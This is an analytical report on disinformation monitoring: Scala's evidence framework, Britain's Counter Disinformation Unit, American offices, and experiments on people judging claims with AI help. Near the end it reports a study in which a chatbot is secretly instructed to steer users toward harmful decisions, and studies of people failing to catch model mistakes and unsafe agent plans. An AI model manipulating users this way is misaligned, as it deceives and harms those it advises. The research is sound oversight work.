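Antonio Scala, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, has proposed a way to match the response to the evidence. His method starts by treating the information manipulation set as a hypothesis that analysts can expand, split or discard. They record what they observed, what they infer from it, and which other explanations remain possible, since ordinary debate, activism and news coverage can all make many people post similar things at once.

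Analysts then rate confidence and severity separately. Confidence is the strength of the evidence that the traces form a manipulation effort. It is low when the signals are weak and an innocent explanation is strong, medium when several indicators agree but doubt remains, and high when coordination is clear and few innocent explanations are plausible. Severity is the harm that would follow if the hypothesis were true. It depends on factors such as the target, the size of the audience and the likely effect on behaviour.

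The separation prevents the common mistake of treating weak evidence of an attack on an election as strong because the stakes are high. Under Scala's framework, high stakes are a reason to investigate faster, but they do not make the hypothesis more likely.

The responses have three levels of friction. Low-friction responses include monitoring, briefing officials and clarifying facts. Medium-friction responses include warning the public about a tactic in advance and notifying a platform. Formal attribution, sanctions and public denunciation are high-friction and need much stronger evidence.

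Scala also divides attribution into levels. Tactical attribution identifies individual traces, operational attribution groups them into a set, and strategic attribution connects the set to an operator or sponsor. Political or legal attribution involves assessing responsibility and deciding what to do about it. In the Rokh Solis case, the Hebrew metadata is tactical, the named set is operational, and the finding about an actor in Israel is strategic. None of these would be enough for France to accuse the Israeli state.

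### A weak signal with high stakes

The hypothetical audio clip about the capital's water supply, which 300 accounts shared three days before an election, shows how the standard would work. Suppose most of the accounts are several years old and some districts did lose water last week. The analyst has little evidence of coordination and a good innocent explanation, so confidence is low. Severity is high because the clip could cause panic or keep people from voting.

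For this combination, Scala recommends urgent monitoring and no public accusation. The table applies his levels of friction to the example.

| Response | Friction | If it is a campaign | If residents are spreading a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the accounts every hour and save the evidence | Low | May reveal the organisers | Costs staff time |
| Ask the water company to state the facts | Low | Weakens the clip | Reassures residents |
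| Notify the platform about the accounts | Medium | May stop fake accounts | Citizens may lose posts before a vote |
| Accuse a foreign state | High | Exposes the sponsor, if the state is the right one | Discredits later warnings |

A statement from the water company is useful whether or not there is a campaign, so the government need not wait to find out. Referring the accounts or accusing a state helps only if the hypothesis is correct. Comparing responses in this way is a more practical guide than the level of friction alone, and it would let the analyst respond on the first day without acting against anyone's account.

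New evidence can then change the rating. Suppose the analyst initially sees a 20% chance of a campaign, or odds of 1 to 4. The software reports that the posts came close together, used similar words and passed through the same few accounts. If each of these signs is three times as likely in a campaign as in an ordinary rumour, and the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 27, which gives 27 to 4, or a probability of 87%. But one popular local page could have caused all three when its followers copied its post. The three would then count as one sign, and the odds would be only 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

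Scala's rule is that confidence grows as different kinds of evidence agree. The rule is easy to misapply because several signs can have the same cause. Scala warns that innocent mobilisation can also produce similarity and that the categories of evidence overlap, but the framework has no method for discounting signs with a common cause. Software that lists these signs separately could therefore make the case look stronger than it is. An analyst should ask what else could have produced each sign, and whether one event could have produced them all.

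The boundaries between the ratings are also imprecise. One analyst might call 43% low confidence and another medium, and that choice could determine whether anyone reports the accounts to the platform. Monitoring has no deadline either. If confidence is still low on the morning of the vote, the framework gives no reason to escalate. This protects the residents, but it would also help an attacker who had left few traces.

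Scala's worked scenario is easier because it combines medium confidence with high severity. He proposes testing the framework in a tabletop exercise that gives participants information about a simulated operation in stages. One group would analyse separate incidents, another would try to attribute the operation first, and a third would use information manipulation sets. The organisers would compare how quickly the groups recognised the operation, how well they judged their own certainty and how often they accused someone too soon. Nobody has yet run the exercise. As described, it always contains a real manipulation effort, so a group that saw manipulation everywhere could recognise it quickly. Scala separately lists innocent cases, such as a financial panic and a community campaign, to check the boundaries of the concept. Giving some participants one of these cases without telling them it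 was innocent would show whether the method also helps analysts recognise when there is no manipulation.

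## British and American monitoring units and the dispute over speech

A French decree limits VIGINUM to operations with a foreign connection. The British unit that does similar work covers false or misleading claims that could harm the public, whoever makes them, and ministers choose its subjects. Two officials reviewed each post before the unit referred it to a social media company, but critics still accused the unit of spying on lawful opponents of government policy. American offices that worked against foreign influence faced a similar accusation, and the federal government has since dismantled many of its defences against such influence.

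### How the Counter Disinformation Unit reviewed posts

Storey (2025), the senior civil servant who oversaw the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), described its work in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The unit began in 2019 as a temporary team for elections. The government reactivated it on 5 March 2020 for the pandemic, and it later became permanent. At its busiest, it had about 25 staff from its own department.

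Ministers chose the subjects, which had to involve a risk to public health, public safety or national security. Analysts or a contractor then searched public posts for keywords, but not for named people. The unit covered honest mistakes as well as lies because intent is hard to judge from a single post.

Staff checked claims against sources such as NHS guidance, the BBC and the fact-checking charity Full Fact. If a post seemed harmful and likely to break a platform's rules, an analyst could recommend a referral. A more experienced or senior colleague reviewed every recommendation, and difficult cases went to a senior civil servant. The compliance policy of the Counter Disinformation Unit (2025) includes a form on which analysts record the rule broken, the post's reach and any concern about free expression. It also bans referrals of posts by journalists, political parties and elected officials.

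| Step | Who decides | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose subjects | Ministers | Questions in Parliament |
| Search public posts | Analysts or a contractor | Review of each search activity every three to six months |
| Report to other departments | Analysts | Removal of personal details where possible |
| Refer a post to a platform | An analyst | A second reviewer for every post |
| Remove or label a post | The platform | The platform's own rules |

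The unit had good reasons to act in some cases. In 2020, people damaged mobile phone masts after false stories linked 5G to Covid-19. In March 2022, the Russian embassy claimed on Twitter that actors had posed as victims of the attack on a maternity hospital in Mariupol. The unit reported the post, and Twitter removed it.

The only published measure of the reviewers' accuracy comes from Twitter data cited in Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023). The unit was supposed to refer only posts that appeared to break Twitter's rules, but only 42% of its reports concerned posts that Twitter judged to break them. Twitter may have misjudged some posts, but the figure suggests that two human reviews did not make the referrals reliable. The government has repeatedly refused to publish the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot work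 out how long the reviewers had for each post or whether the second review was a formality.

### Lawful critics in government reports

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, investigated the CDU and other government units from 2021. It used freedom of information requests and helped public figures obtain the data the units held about them. The group's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) says that all of these figures had criticised the government in comments that one of the units collected.

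The Conservative MP David Davis appeared in a Rapid Response Unit report on "vaccine hesitancy" because he had argued that vaccine passports were discriminatory. The unit was a separate media-monitoring team in the Cabinet Office. A report on Covid misinformation and disinformation included a tweet in which a Big Brother Watch employee shared a petition from Parliament's website. Another report named the academic Alex de Figueiredo, statistics lead of a project that studies public confidence in vaccines, as a potential source of misinformation after he questioned whether all children needed a Covid vaccine.

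These cases come from a group that campaigns to close the units, and from public figures who had reason to suspect someone was watching them. They do not show what share of the monitoring concerned lawful criticism. A post could also appear in a report without anyone having asked a platform to remove it. DSIT, the technology department that took over the CDU in 2023, answered that the unit monitored narratives rather than individuals, but might collect names incidentally.

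The cases nonetheless show a gap in the safeguards. The second reviewer and the ban on flagging journalists and politicians applied to referrals, but did not stop staff from recording the same people's posts in reports for other departments.

More careful staff might still have included these posts. Davis's argument could have made people less willing to accept the government's vaccination policy, so it was relevant to a report on vaccine hesitancy. An analyst who included it might have been following the assignment correctly, and the assignment was the reason an MP's opinion was in the same file as false medical claims.

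The test for falsehood had a similar flaw. NHS guidance is a good authority on whether bleach cures Covid, but a poor one on whether the NHS should vaccinate all children against it, because the guidance is what the critic disputes. The government's own vaccine advisers at first recommended against offering the vaccine to all teenagers.

### The government's defence and the Covid Inquiry

Storey told the Inquiry that harm to the government's political agenda was outside the unit's remit. Civil servants had a duty of political neutrality, and the platforms alone decided whether to remove a post. The government also said that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, more than 95% of referrals had concerned state-backed disinformation. If so, the unit's referrals were much closer to its national security purpose than the complaints about pandemic reports suggest.

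The Inquiry largely accepted this defence in April 2026. *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the Inquiry found the unit's work "lawful, necessary and proportionate" and noted that the unit had not accessed private data. The Inquiry also acknowledged that some bereaved families and people injured by vaccines felt stigmatised when their posts were labelled as misinformation. Molly Kingsley, who had campaigned to keep schools open, rejected the finding. Her tweet calling school closures "unforgivable" had been flagged to the unit.

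Carlo (2026), the director of Big Brother Watch, had submitted contrary evidence to the Inquiry, stating that the unit routinely recorded lawful and truthful speech. Big Brother Watch complains in *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) that the Inquiry left this evidence out of its report. The Inquiry also pointed to the unit's clear policies, but the single compliance policy was not finalised until March 2023, after the pandemic work. Storey says that this policy brought together existing processes. The unit could have obeyed the law throughout and still monitored too much, since the law did not prevent ministers from choosing a broad subject to monitor.

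Platforms decide freely how to respond to the unit's referrals, but they may find it hard to treat a message from DSIT as just another complaint, even when it contains no threat. The unit had "trusted flagger" status, which gave its referrals priority. Big Brother Watch adds that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found that Facebook was much more likely to act without question on reports from the state. DSIT also sponsors Ofcom, the independent regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act.

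The Rapid Response Unit shows why official assurances need checking. The government said the unit had never contacted social media companies. But Big Brother Watch obtained an email of 10 April 2020 in which a member of the unit asked Facebook to delete a post "urgently". In the post, a courier said he would deliver Covid tests the next morning. The government closed the unit in August 2022.

### A new name and the Southport riots

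In October 2023 the CDU became the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT), according to a written answer quoted in Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit*. Its remit no longer listed public health as a separate category but still included public safety. Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) reports that the number of posts the government flagged fell by 95% after the group published its investigation. The report gives no totals, so the fall could reflect greater caution, the end of the pandemic or both.

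The team's work during the riots of August 2024 shows how difficult its remit remains. A false rumour that a Muslim asylum seeker had killed three girls in Southport helped set off violence across England. Cook's *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts* describes emails that NSOIT sent to TikTok on 3 and 4 August, as rioters attacked asylum hotels. An official warned that protests at hotels could turn violent. One post the team raised showed a rejected freedom of information request about the hotels' locations. The team also mentioned "concerning narratives" about "two-tier" policing, the accusation that police treated white protesters more harshly.

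The team had a strong public safety reason to contact TikTok that weekend, and its emails asked how the company was handling the content but did not request its removal. However, an accusation of unfair policing is also ordinary political criticism, which the government had an interest in discouraging. A DSIT official later said the team had seen no specific signs of foreign interference at the time. A rule like VIGINUM's would have kept the team out of the political argument, but it would also have kept it from responding to a rumour that was putting people in danger.

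The public learned of the emails because a committee of the US House of Representatives had subpoenaed TikTok. British MPs have had less success in getting information. At a hearing in April 2026, recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan refused to say how many posts the team had flagged in the past year or what share the platforms had removed. He argued that the figures would show hostile actors the team's capacity, and offered to brief the committee.

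The same MPs complained that the government was doing too little against foreign states. The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, described 1,300 Iranian bots that had posed as Scottish nationalists and vanished when Iran's internet went down. She had struggled to find out who was responsible for dealing with them. Narayan was also dissatisfied with Britain's response to foreign campaigns. Britain can therefore have a unit that watches too much domestic speech and still miss foreign operations. DSIT's brief concerns effects on British audiences, whoever causes them, and other departments are largely responsible for dealing with foreign states.

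### What is known of the British AI tools

Between January 2021 and August 2023, the British government paid the company Logically about £1.9 million under three contracts. Logically used AI and other tools to monitor false and misleading narratives, and CDU analysts used the results to find harmful posts. The contracts forbade Logically to monitor individuals. DSIT's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024) names Crisp Thinking as a later contractor and says the team does not use personal data for automated decisions or profiling.

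The government has also commissioned its own tool, the Counter Disinformation Data Platform. The Free Speech Union quotes a Telegraph report that the AI company Faculty received a £2.3 million contract to build it. The software can look for foreign interference, detect deepfakes and analyse narratives on social media. In *Fighting back against online foreign interference*, Faculty's chief executive, Warner (2025), says the software cannot target individuals or determine what is disinformation.

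These limits would leave the judgement to people but would not restrict which subjects they monitor. Software that groups posts by narrative could group criticism of asylum policy as easily as Russian stories about Ukraine. Outsiders also cannot check the limits. DSIT withheld the platform's operating model in its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, saying that hostile actors could use it to refine their methods. The response does list a contract with the consultancy Oliver Wyman to evaluate the project. A published summary of that evaluation could give error rates without explaining how to evade the software.

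### DARPA's INCAS programme

DARPA, the American military's research agency, took on a more ambitious technical task with its Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) programme. According to DARPA's *INCAS*, analysts were relying on keyword searches and marketing tools, and reading hundreds or thousands of documents by hand. They could easily miss a slow campaign that never produced a trending topic. Their confidence in their conclusions was subjective and open to confirmation bias, so the programme aimed to quantify it.

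In September 2021, DARPA (2021) announced teams for five research areas:

1. Software that detects signs of influence in messages in several languages.
2. Methods that divide the audience into groups by worldview, morals and values as well as demographics, and relate these to how people respond.
3. Tools for modelling a campaign over time and across platforms under an analyst's guidance.
4. A testbed with social media data.
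5. Independent evaluation, including test data with known answers.

Uncharted Software led the third area, which included the analyst's interface. It was meant to let an analyst build several models of a campaign and compare them. This could give the analyst more control than a list of alerts, because the analyst can still see a rival explanation beside the one the software favours. DARPA now lists the programme as complete. Its summary describes these aims but gives no accuracy figures and names no agency that adopted the tools.

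The second area matters most for civil liberties. To explain why a message succeeds, the software has to classify its audience, which for a foreign campaign against the United States is largely American. A profile of which citizens are receptive to a Russian message would also interest a politician who wanted to persuade them. An analyst could check that people were classified accurately, but that would make the profile more useful for either purpose.

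### The dispute over American offices

American critics object more to the government's relationship with platforms than to any particular software. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a Senate Commerce Committee report produced under the Republican senator Ted Cruz, concludes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) exceeded its authority and the limits of the First Amendment by pressuring social media companies. On this view, an agency created to protect infrastructure from foreign and cyber threats had begun to police Americans' speech. The concern is serious because a government that cannot legally ban an opinion might get the same result by asking a company to remove it.

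The State Department's Global Engagement Center, since dismantled, faced a similar accusation. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, said documents showed it was heavily involved in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that the Stanford Internet Observatory started.

*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, a newsletter by one of the people who ran the partnership, gives the defenders' account. The center sent 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. None of the tips contained a request for censorship. The partnership's researchers, who worked outside the government, screened the tips and rejected six. They considered the other nine worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what the partnership sent them. The writer is defending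 their own work, but anyone with the documents can check such small numbers. The account does not settle the broader charge against CISA, which is a different agency.

Defenders also point to lost knowledge. Between 2019 and 2024 the Observatory published more than 70 analyses of account removals and influence operations, including some run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Platforms often gave outside researchers data on the accounts they had removed, so the public did not have to rely on what a company or government said.

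Kedian (2026) writes in *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too* that by October 2026 the federal government had dismantled the machinery it had built against covert foreign influence. Shortly before the November midterm elections, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening. Platforms can still act alone. In September, X announced that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. But platforms cannot easily warn state election offices about threats that only intelligence agencies have seen.

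Closing a monitoring office ends its legitimate work along with any abuse, and it does not stop other agencies from monitoring speech. IBTimes UK's *ICE Monitors 9 Social Media Platforms in Real Time* (December 2026) described a programme at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The programme's stated purpose is to find threats to the agency and its operations. The requirements for contractors included using AI and reporting the number of negative references to ICE. The agency does not notify people whose posts it captures. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, denies trying to suppress free speech.

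Although the programme is not a defence against foreign influence, it clearly shows the limits of human review. Suppose that software flags 1,000 posts as negative about ICE, and that 100 are really about ice on the roads. A careful reviewer removes those 100. The remaining list is accurate, but most of the people on it may be citizens who lawfully criticised the agency that ordered it. By correcting the software's errors, the reviewer has made the list more effective for a purpose that many people would consider illegitimate.

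### Limits that a reviewer cannot supply

A bad mandate has to be corrected from outside the review process, most directly by narrowing its scope. Britain's ban on referring journalists and politicians could also cover the internal reports, and Britain could exclude opinions about policy, whoever expresses them. Big Brother Watch asks why ordinary citizens should have less protection than MPs. Requiring foreign involvement would go further, but the rule should allow an exception for immediate danger, such as the attacks on hotels in 2024. The exception could expire after a few days unless someone outside the department renewed it.

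Storey confirmed that no specific regulator oversaw the CDU. The ICO (2024), the data protection regulator, treated its concerns about the unit as an "incident" and did not open a full investigation. The ICO's powers also concern personal data, whereas the main question is whether a subject belonged in the unit's remit at all. When asked for NSOIT's statutory basis in October 2025, Narayan (2025) named no statute in *National Security Online Information Team* and replied that ministers keep the work under review. Ministers are accountable to voters, which gives them some right to set priorities, but they should not be the only judges of whether monitoring their critics is necessary.

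An independent body with security clearance could resolve much of the factual dispute by reading a random sample of the posts in internal reports. If 60 of 200 were lawful criticism, the share among all the posts would probably lie between 24% and 36%. Such a sample would be far better evidence than a campaign group's chosen examples or a minister's assurance.

Publishing yearly totals of referrals and removals, after a delay, would let others judge the results and see whether platforms still reject most referrals, as Twitter did. Attackers would learn little from these totals about what the team can detect today. Full Fact took a similar position in The Daily Telegraph's *On watch Teams tackling disinformation*, accepting that some of this work must stay secret but saying that the government could be more open. Its director had seen heavily redacted minutes of a government forum on disinformation.

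Redress is the hardest safeguard to provide because people rarely know that a unit has recorded or referred their posts. Big Brother Watch's lawyers advised that a challenge to NSOIT's policy had almost no chance without a known victim. The team now removes more personal details from its records, which protects privacy but makes it harder for people to find records about themselves. Platforms could tell users when a government referral led to a removal and let them appeal. For posts that officials only recorded, the independent body would have to look for mistakes on the public's behalf and be able to order deletion.

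## Experiments on people who judge claims and images with AI help

In Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, two officials checked every post before referring it, yet Twitter judged that fewer than half of the referred posts broke its rules. The published figures do not show what either official would have decided alone, or how much the contractor's software had influenced them. Experiments can answer such questions because researchers pick material with known answers, have people and an AI system judge it separately, and then have people judge it with the AI's help. On average, people with AI help have not outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, although many proposals for operator control assume that they will. The exceptions depended on which cases people received and what the screen showed them.

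### Aircraft, birds and hotel reviews

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in a military setting with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that it was still in training. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct.

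Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was highest, at 25%, among people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course meant to make operators more careful with AI could lead some of them to trust it more.

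The curve shows how often people switched, but it does not directly show how often the AI led them into error, because switching is sensible when the advice is correct. The participants were also close to guessing, so they had little reason to defend their first answers. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft, when chance would have given 2.5.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of people or AI alone. They did worst on decisions between fixed options, such as an operator's choice to approve or reject a referral. They did better on tasks such as writing, although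 the gain there was not statistically significant.

Two of the pooled experiments used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, but people's own ability differed:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classify pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The same pattern held across the whole collection. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which many designers rely on to keep operators alert, made no significant difference on average.

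The analysis covers systems from before mid-2023 and tasks that researchers happened to choose. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

A reviewer who sees an AI's answers can overturn its mistakes, but also its correct answers. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 claims as true or false and gets 800 right, and three reviewers then check its work.

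| Reviewer | Mistakes overturned | Correct answers overturned | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 100 of 200 (50%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 868 |
| Deferential | 20 of 200 (10%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 788 |
| Distrustful | 100 of 200 (50%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 660 |

The distrustful reviewer catches as many of the machine's mistakes as the discerning one, but also overrules so many correct answers that the results are far worse than if nobody had checked them. Only the discerning reviewer can tell reasonably well when the machine is wrong.

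In general, when there are only two possible answers, the final accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*, where *a* is the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the reviewer overturns, and *d* is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overturns. The reviewer improves on the AI only if *c*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). In the example, *a*/(1 − *a*) is 4, so the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct answer.

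That requirement gets much harder to meet as the AI improves. If a newer model gets 950 of the 1,000 claims right, the required ratio is 19, but the discerning reviewer's ratio is 12.5. With the same habits that improved the old model's results, this person now corrects 25 mistakes but spoils 38 correct answers, bringing the total down to 937. In the bird experiment, by contrast, the AI made 27 mistakes per 100 pictures, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them to reach 90%.

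Counting all errors equally can understate the reviewer's value. An agency might accept 38 new errors for 25 corrections if the corrections spare citizens from false accusations and the new errors are missed campaigns that will probably surface again. It would then need to measure false accusations and missed campaigns separately. The example also assumes that the reviewer has time to read every claim. This would be doubtful with hundreds of alerts a day, as in the illustration of NATO's proposed warning system.

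### Evidence without a verdict

Human-AI complementarity means that people and AI make different mistakes, so a good combination can be more accurate than either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind achieved this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by giving people only the cases on which the AI was unsure. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Skilled raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The researchers also recruited 475 paid volunteers online, who could do their own research. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

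The AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the volunteers' was 71.3%. Using the volunteers' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. This division of work avoids much of the difficulty in the example above, because when the AI is 60.5% accurate, a reviewer needs to be only about one and a half times as likely to overturn a mistake as a correct answer.

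The team then tested what to show people for these uncertain sentences. A separate group of about 72 volunteers saw each version of the screen. The table gives the main results, split by whether the AI's verdict was correct.

| What volunteers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
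| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
| The same, with confidence added | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Overall verdict and confidence only | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The selected quotations were the only display that helped volunteers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The fuller displays helped most when the AI was right, but made volunteers rely on it too much when it was wrong, despite an on-screen warning that its ratings could be incorrect. Confidence scores were fairly accurate, but they did not prevent this overreliance either.

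When volunteers with quotations judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, with about 69 more sentences judged correctly than by the AI alone. Part of this gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which value worked best on the same sentences, which tends to make results look better than they are.

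By a later round, the volunteers' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An agency that tests a display on new recruits therefore cannot assume that it will still suit them a year later.

The sentences came from ordinary use of a chatbot, and the experiment did not include false evidence planted on the web. Some influence operations run networks of news sites, and an accurate quotation from one of those sites could mislead an analyst as easily as a bad verdict could.

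### Questions about deception

Rishub Jain, who led the DeepMind study with Sophie Bridgers, also led two follow-ups outside the company that covered a wider range of tasks. In the earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. More than 420 online volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. Excluding one set of questions that was too easy for the AI, the AI scored 68.9%, the volunteers' majority vote scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to show that the 0.4-point gain over the AI alone was real.

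There was little to gain because the volunteers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. Sending people the cases where the AI is uncertain had worked for fact-checking, but it helps little if an AI is just as confident when someone has deceived it.

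On the questions where the AI was least confident, some volunteers saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but their 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. Volunteers tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

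Other volunteers received questions that the AI had broken into smaller parts, and they answered the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with searching for facts and reading long texts, but not with spotting deception. The AI divided a suspicious conversation by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice, and none of the questions covered whether a speaker was behaving suspiciously. The same problem could arise with a tool that splits an analyst's case into claims about posting times and shared links. The analyst could check every claim correctly without considering whether a local event explained them all.

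In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues found more room for improvement. They gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 volunteers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three volunteers were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Accuracy would have been 78.0% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either had it. People's mistakes also overlapped less with Sonnet's or Gemini's than the two models' mistakes did with each other, which is a good argument for having a person, rather than a second model, check a model's answers.

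AI help removed much of this advantage. Some volunteers saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with short reasons and in random order. Others worked through questions that Gemini had split into parts, many of which were already filled in.

| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Parts prepared by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the same model got wrong | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | 20.6% | 21.8% |
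| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two points, but the volunteers became much worse at catching the model's mistakes, which is the main reason to have them. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would probably have kept Gemini's help. Out of 1,000 questions, groups without help could have corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors, compared with about 71 for groups that saw its three answers.

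Shi and colleagues also tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer. Even with the best selection rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone.

These comparisons were between groups of ratings, so they cannot establish that the help caused the difference. The assistants also had no web search, although the models did when they answered some of the factual questions alone, so poor advice may explain part of the decline. But people did worse on questions the model got wrong and better on those it got right. This pattern is what one would expect if they were copying its answers, and it fits the earlier experiments.

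Shi and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would preserve the independent answer for comparison, but it would not stop people from abandoning it. Participants in the aircraft experiment also committed to an answer first, and some still changed it to follow wrong advice.

### Recognising AI-written news

In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 participants judged news texts without machine help, rating whether a person or a machine had written each one and whether it was real or fake. They recognised AI-written material 58.4% of the time, not much better than guessing, and fake material 68.1% of the time. The AI texts came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and people would probably find text from current models harder to recognise. The study did not include images, audio or video.

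Participants who knew more about fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate. They resembled the distrustful reviewer in the example, who rejects more of everything. Training that only teaches analysts to doubt what they read could have the same effect.

Taking more time seemed to help people judge whether news was fake. Judgements that took longer than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. Accuracy fell from 71.2% in the first ten judgements to 60.9% in the 21st to 30th. Loth and colleagues suggest that large volumes of material could exhaust people's ability to evaluate it. The evidence for this is weak, because participants made fewer than five judgements each on average, so the later figure comes from the minority who kept going, and they may have differed from the rest.

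The hotel review experiment remains the closest comparison for people with machine help. The AI raised readers' accuracy from 55% to 69%, but they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

### Warnings about a manipulative adviser

An AI assistant may also be trying to influence the person it advises. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that warns users while this is happening. The screen is called DISARM ("Disclosing Incentives and Strategies to Aid Resistance to Manipulation") and is unrelated to the DISARM framework, the catalogue of influence techniques.

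The 488 participants, all in the United States, asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday subject and exchanged seven to ten messages with it. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might get arguments for high-risk decisions. After the third reply, 238 participants began to see labels under manipulative messages. They could open a label to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the chatbot's hidden motive. The other 250 used the same chatbot without labels.

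Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a related statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. Those without labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, while those with labels moved 3.3, or 78% less. Participants with labels also considered the chatbot less ethical and less reliable. The labels had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice. In about 40% of their messages, participants carried on the conversation without resisting.

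The effect was large, but it depended on warning labels that a real defender could not produce, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for which tactic to use in each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. No participants talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much good advice people would reject because of a false warning.

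The result is consistent with the finding that verdicts cause over-reliance. People paid attention to the labels on the screen in both experiments, but the DISARM labels were much more reliable than the fact-checker's verdicts on uncertain sentences. If the weak classifier had produced the labels, the same screen might have turned people against sound advice. Participants rated the statement immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the protection lasted.

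### Cadets and intelligence analysts

Most of these experiments used members of the public. The closest test with military personnel is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

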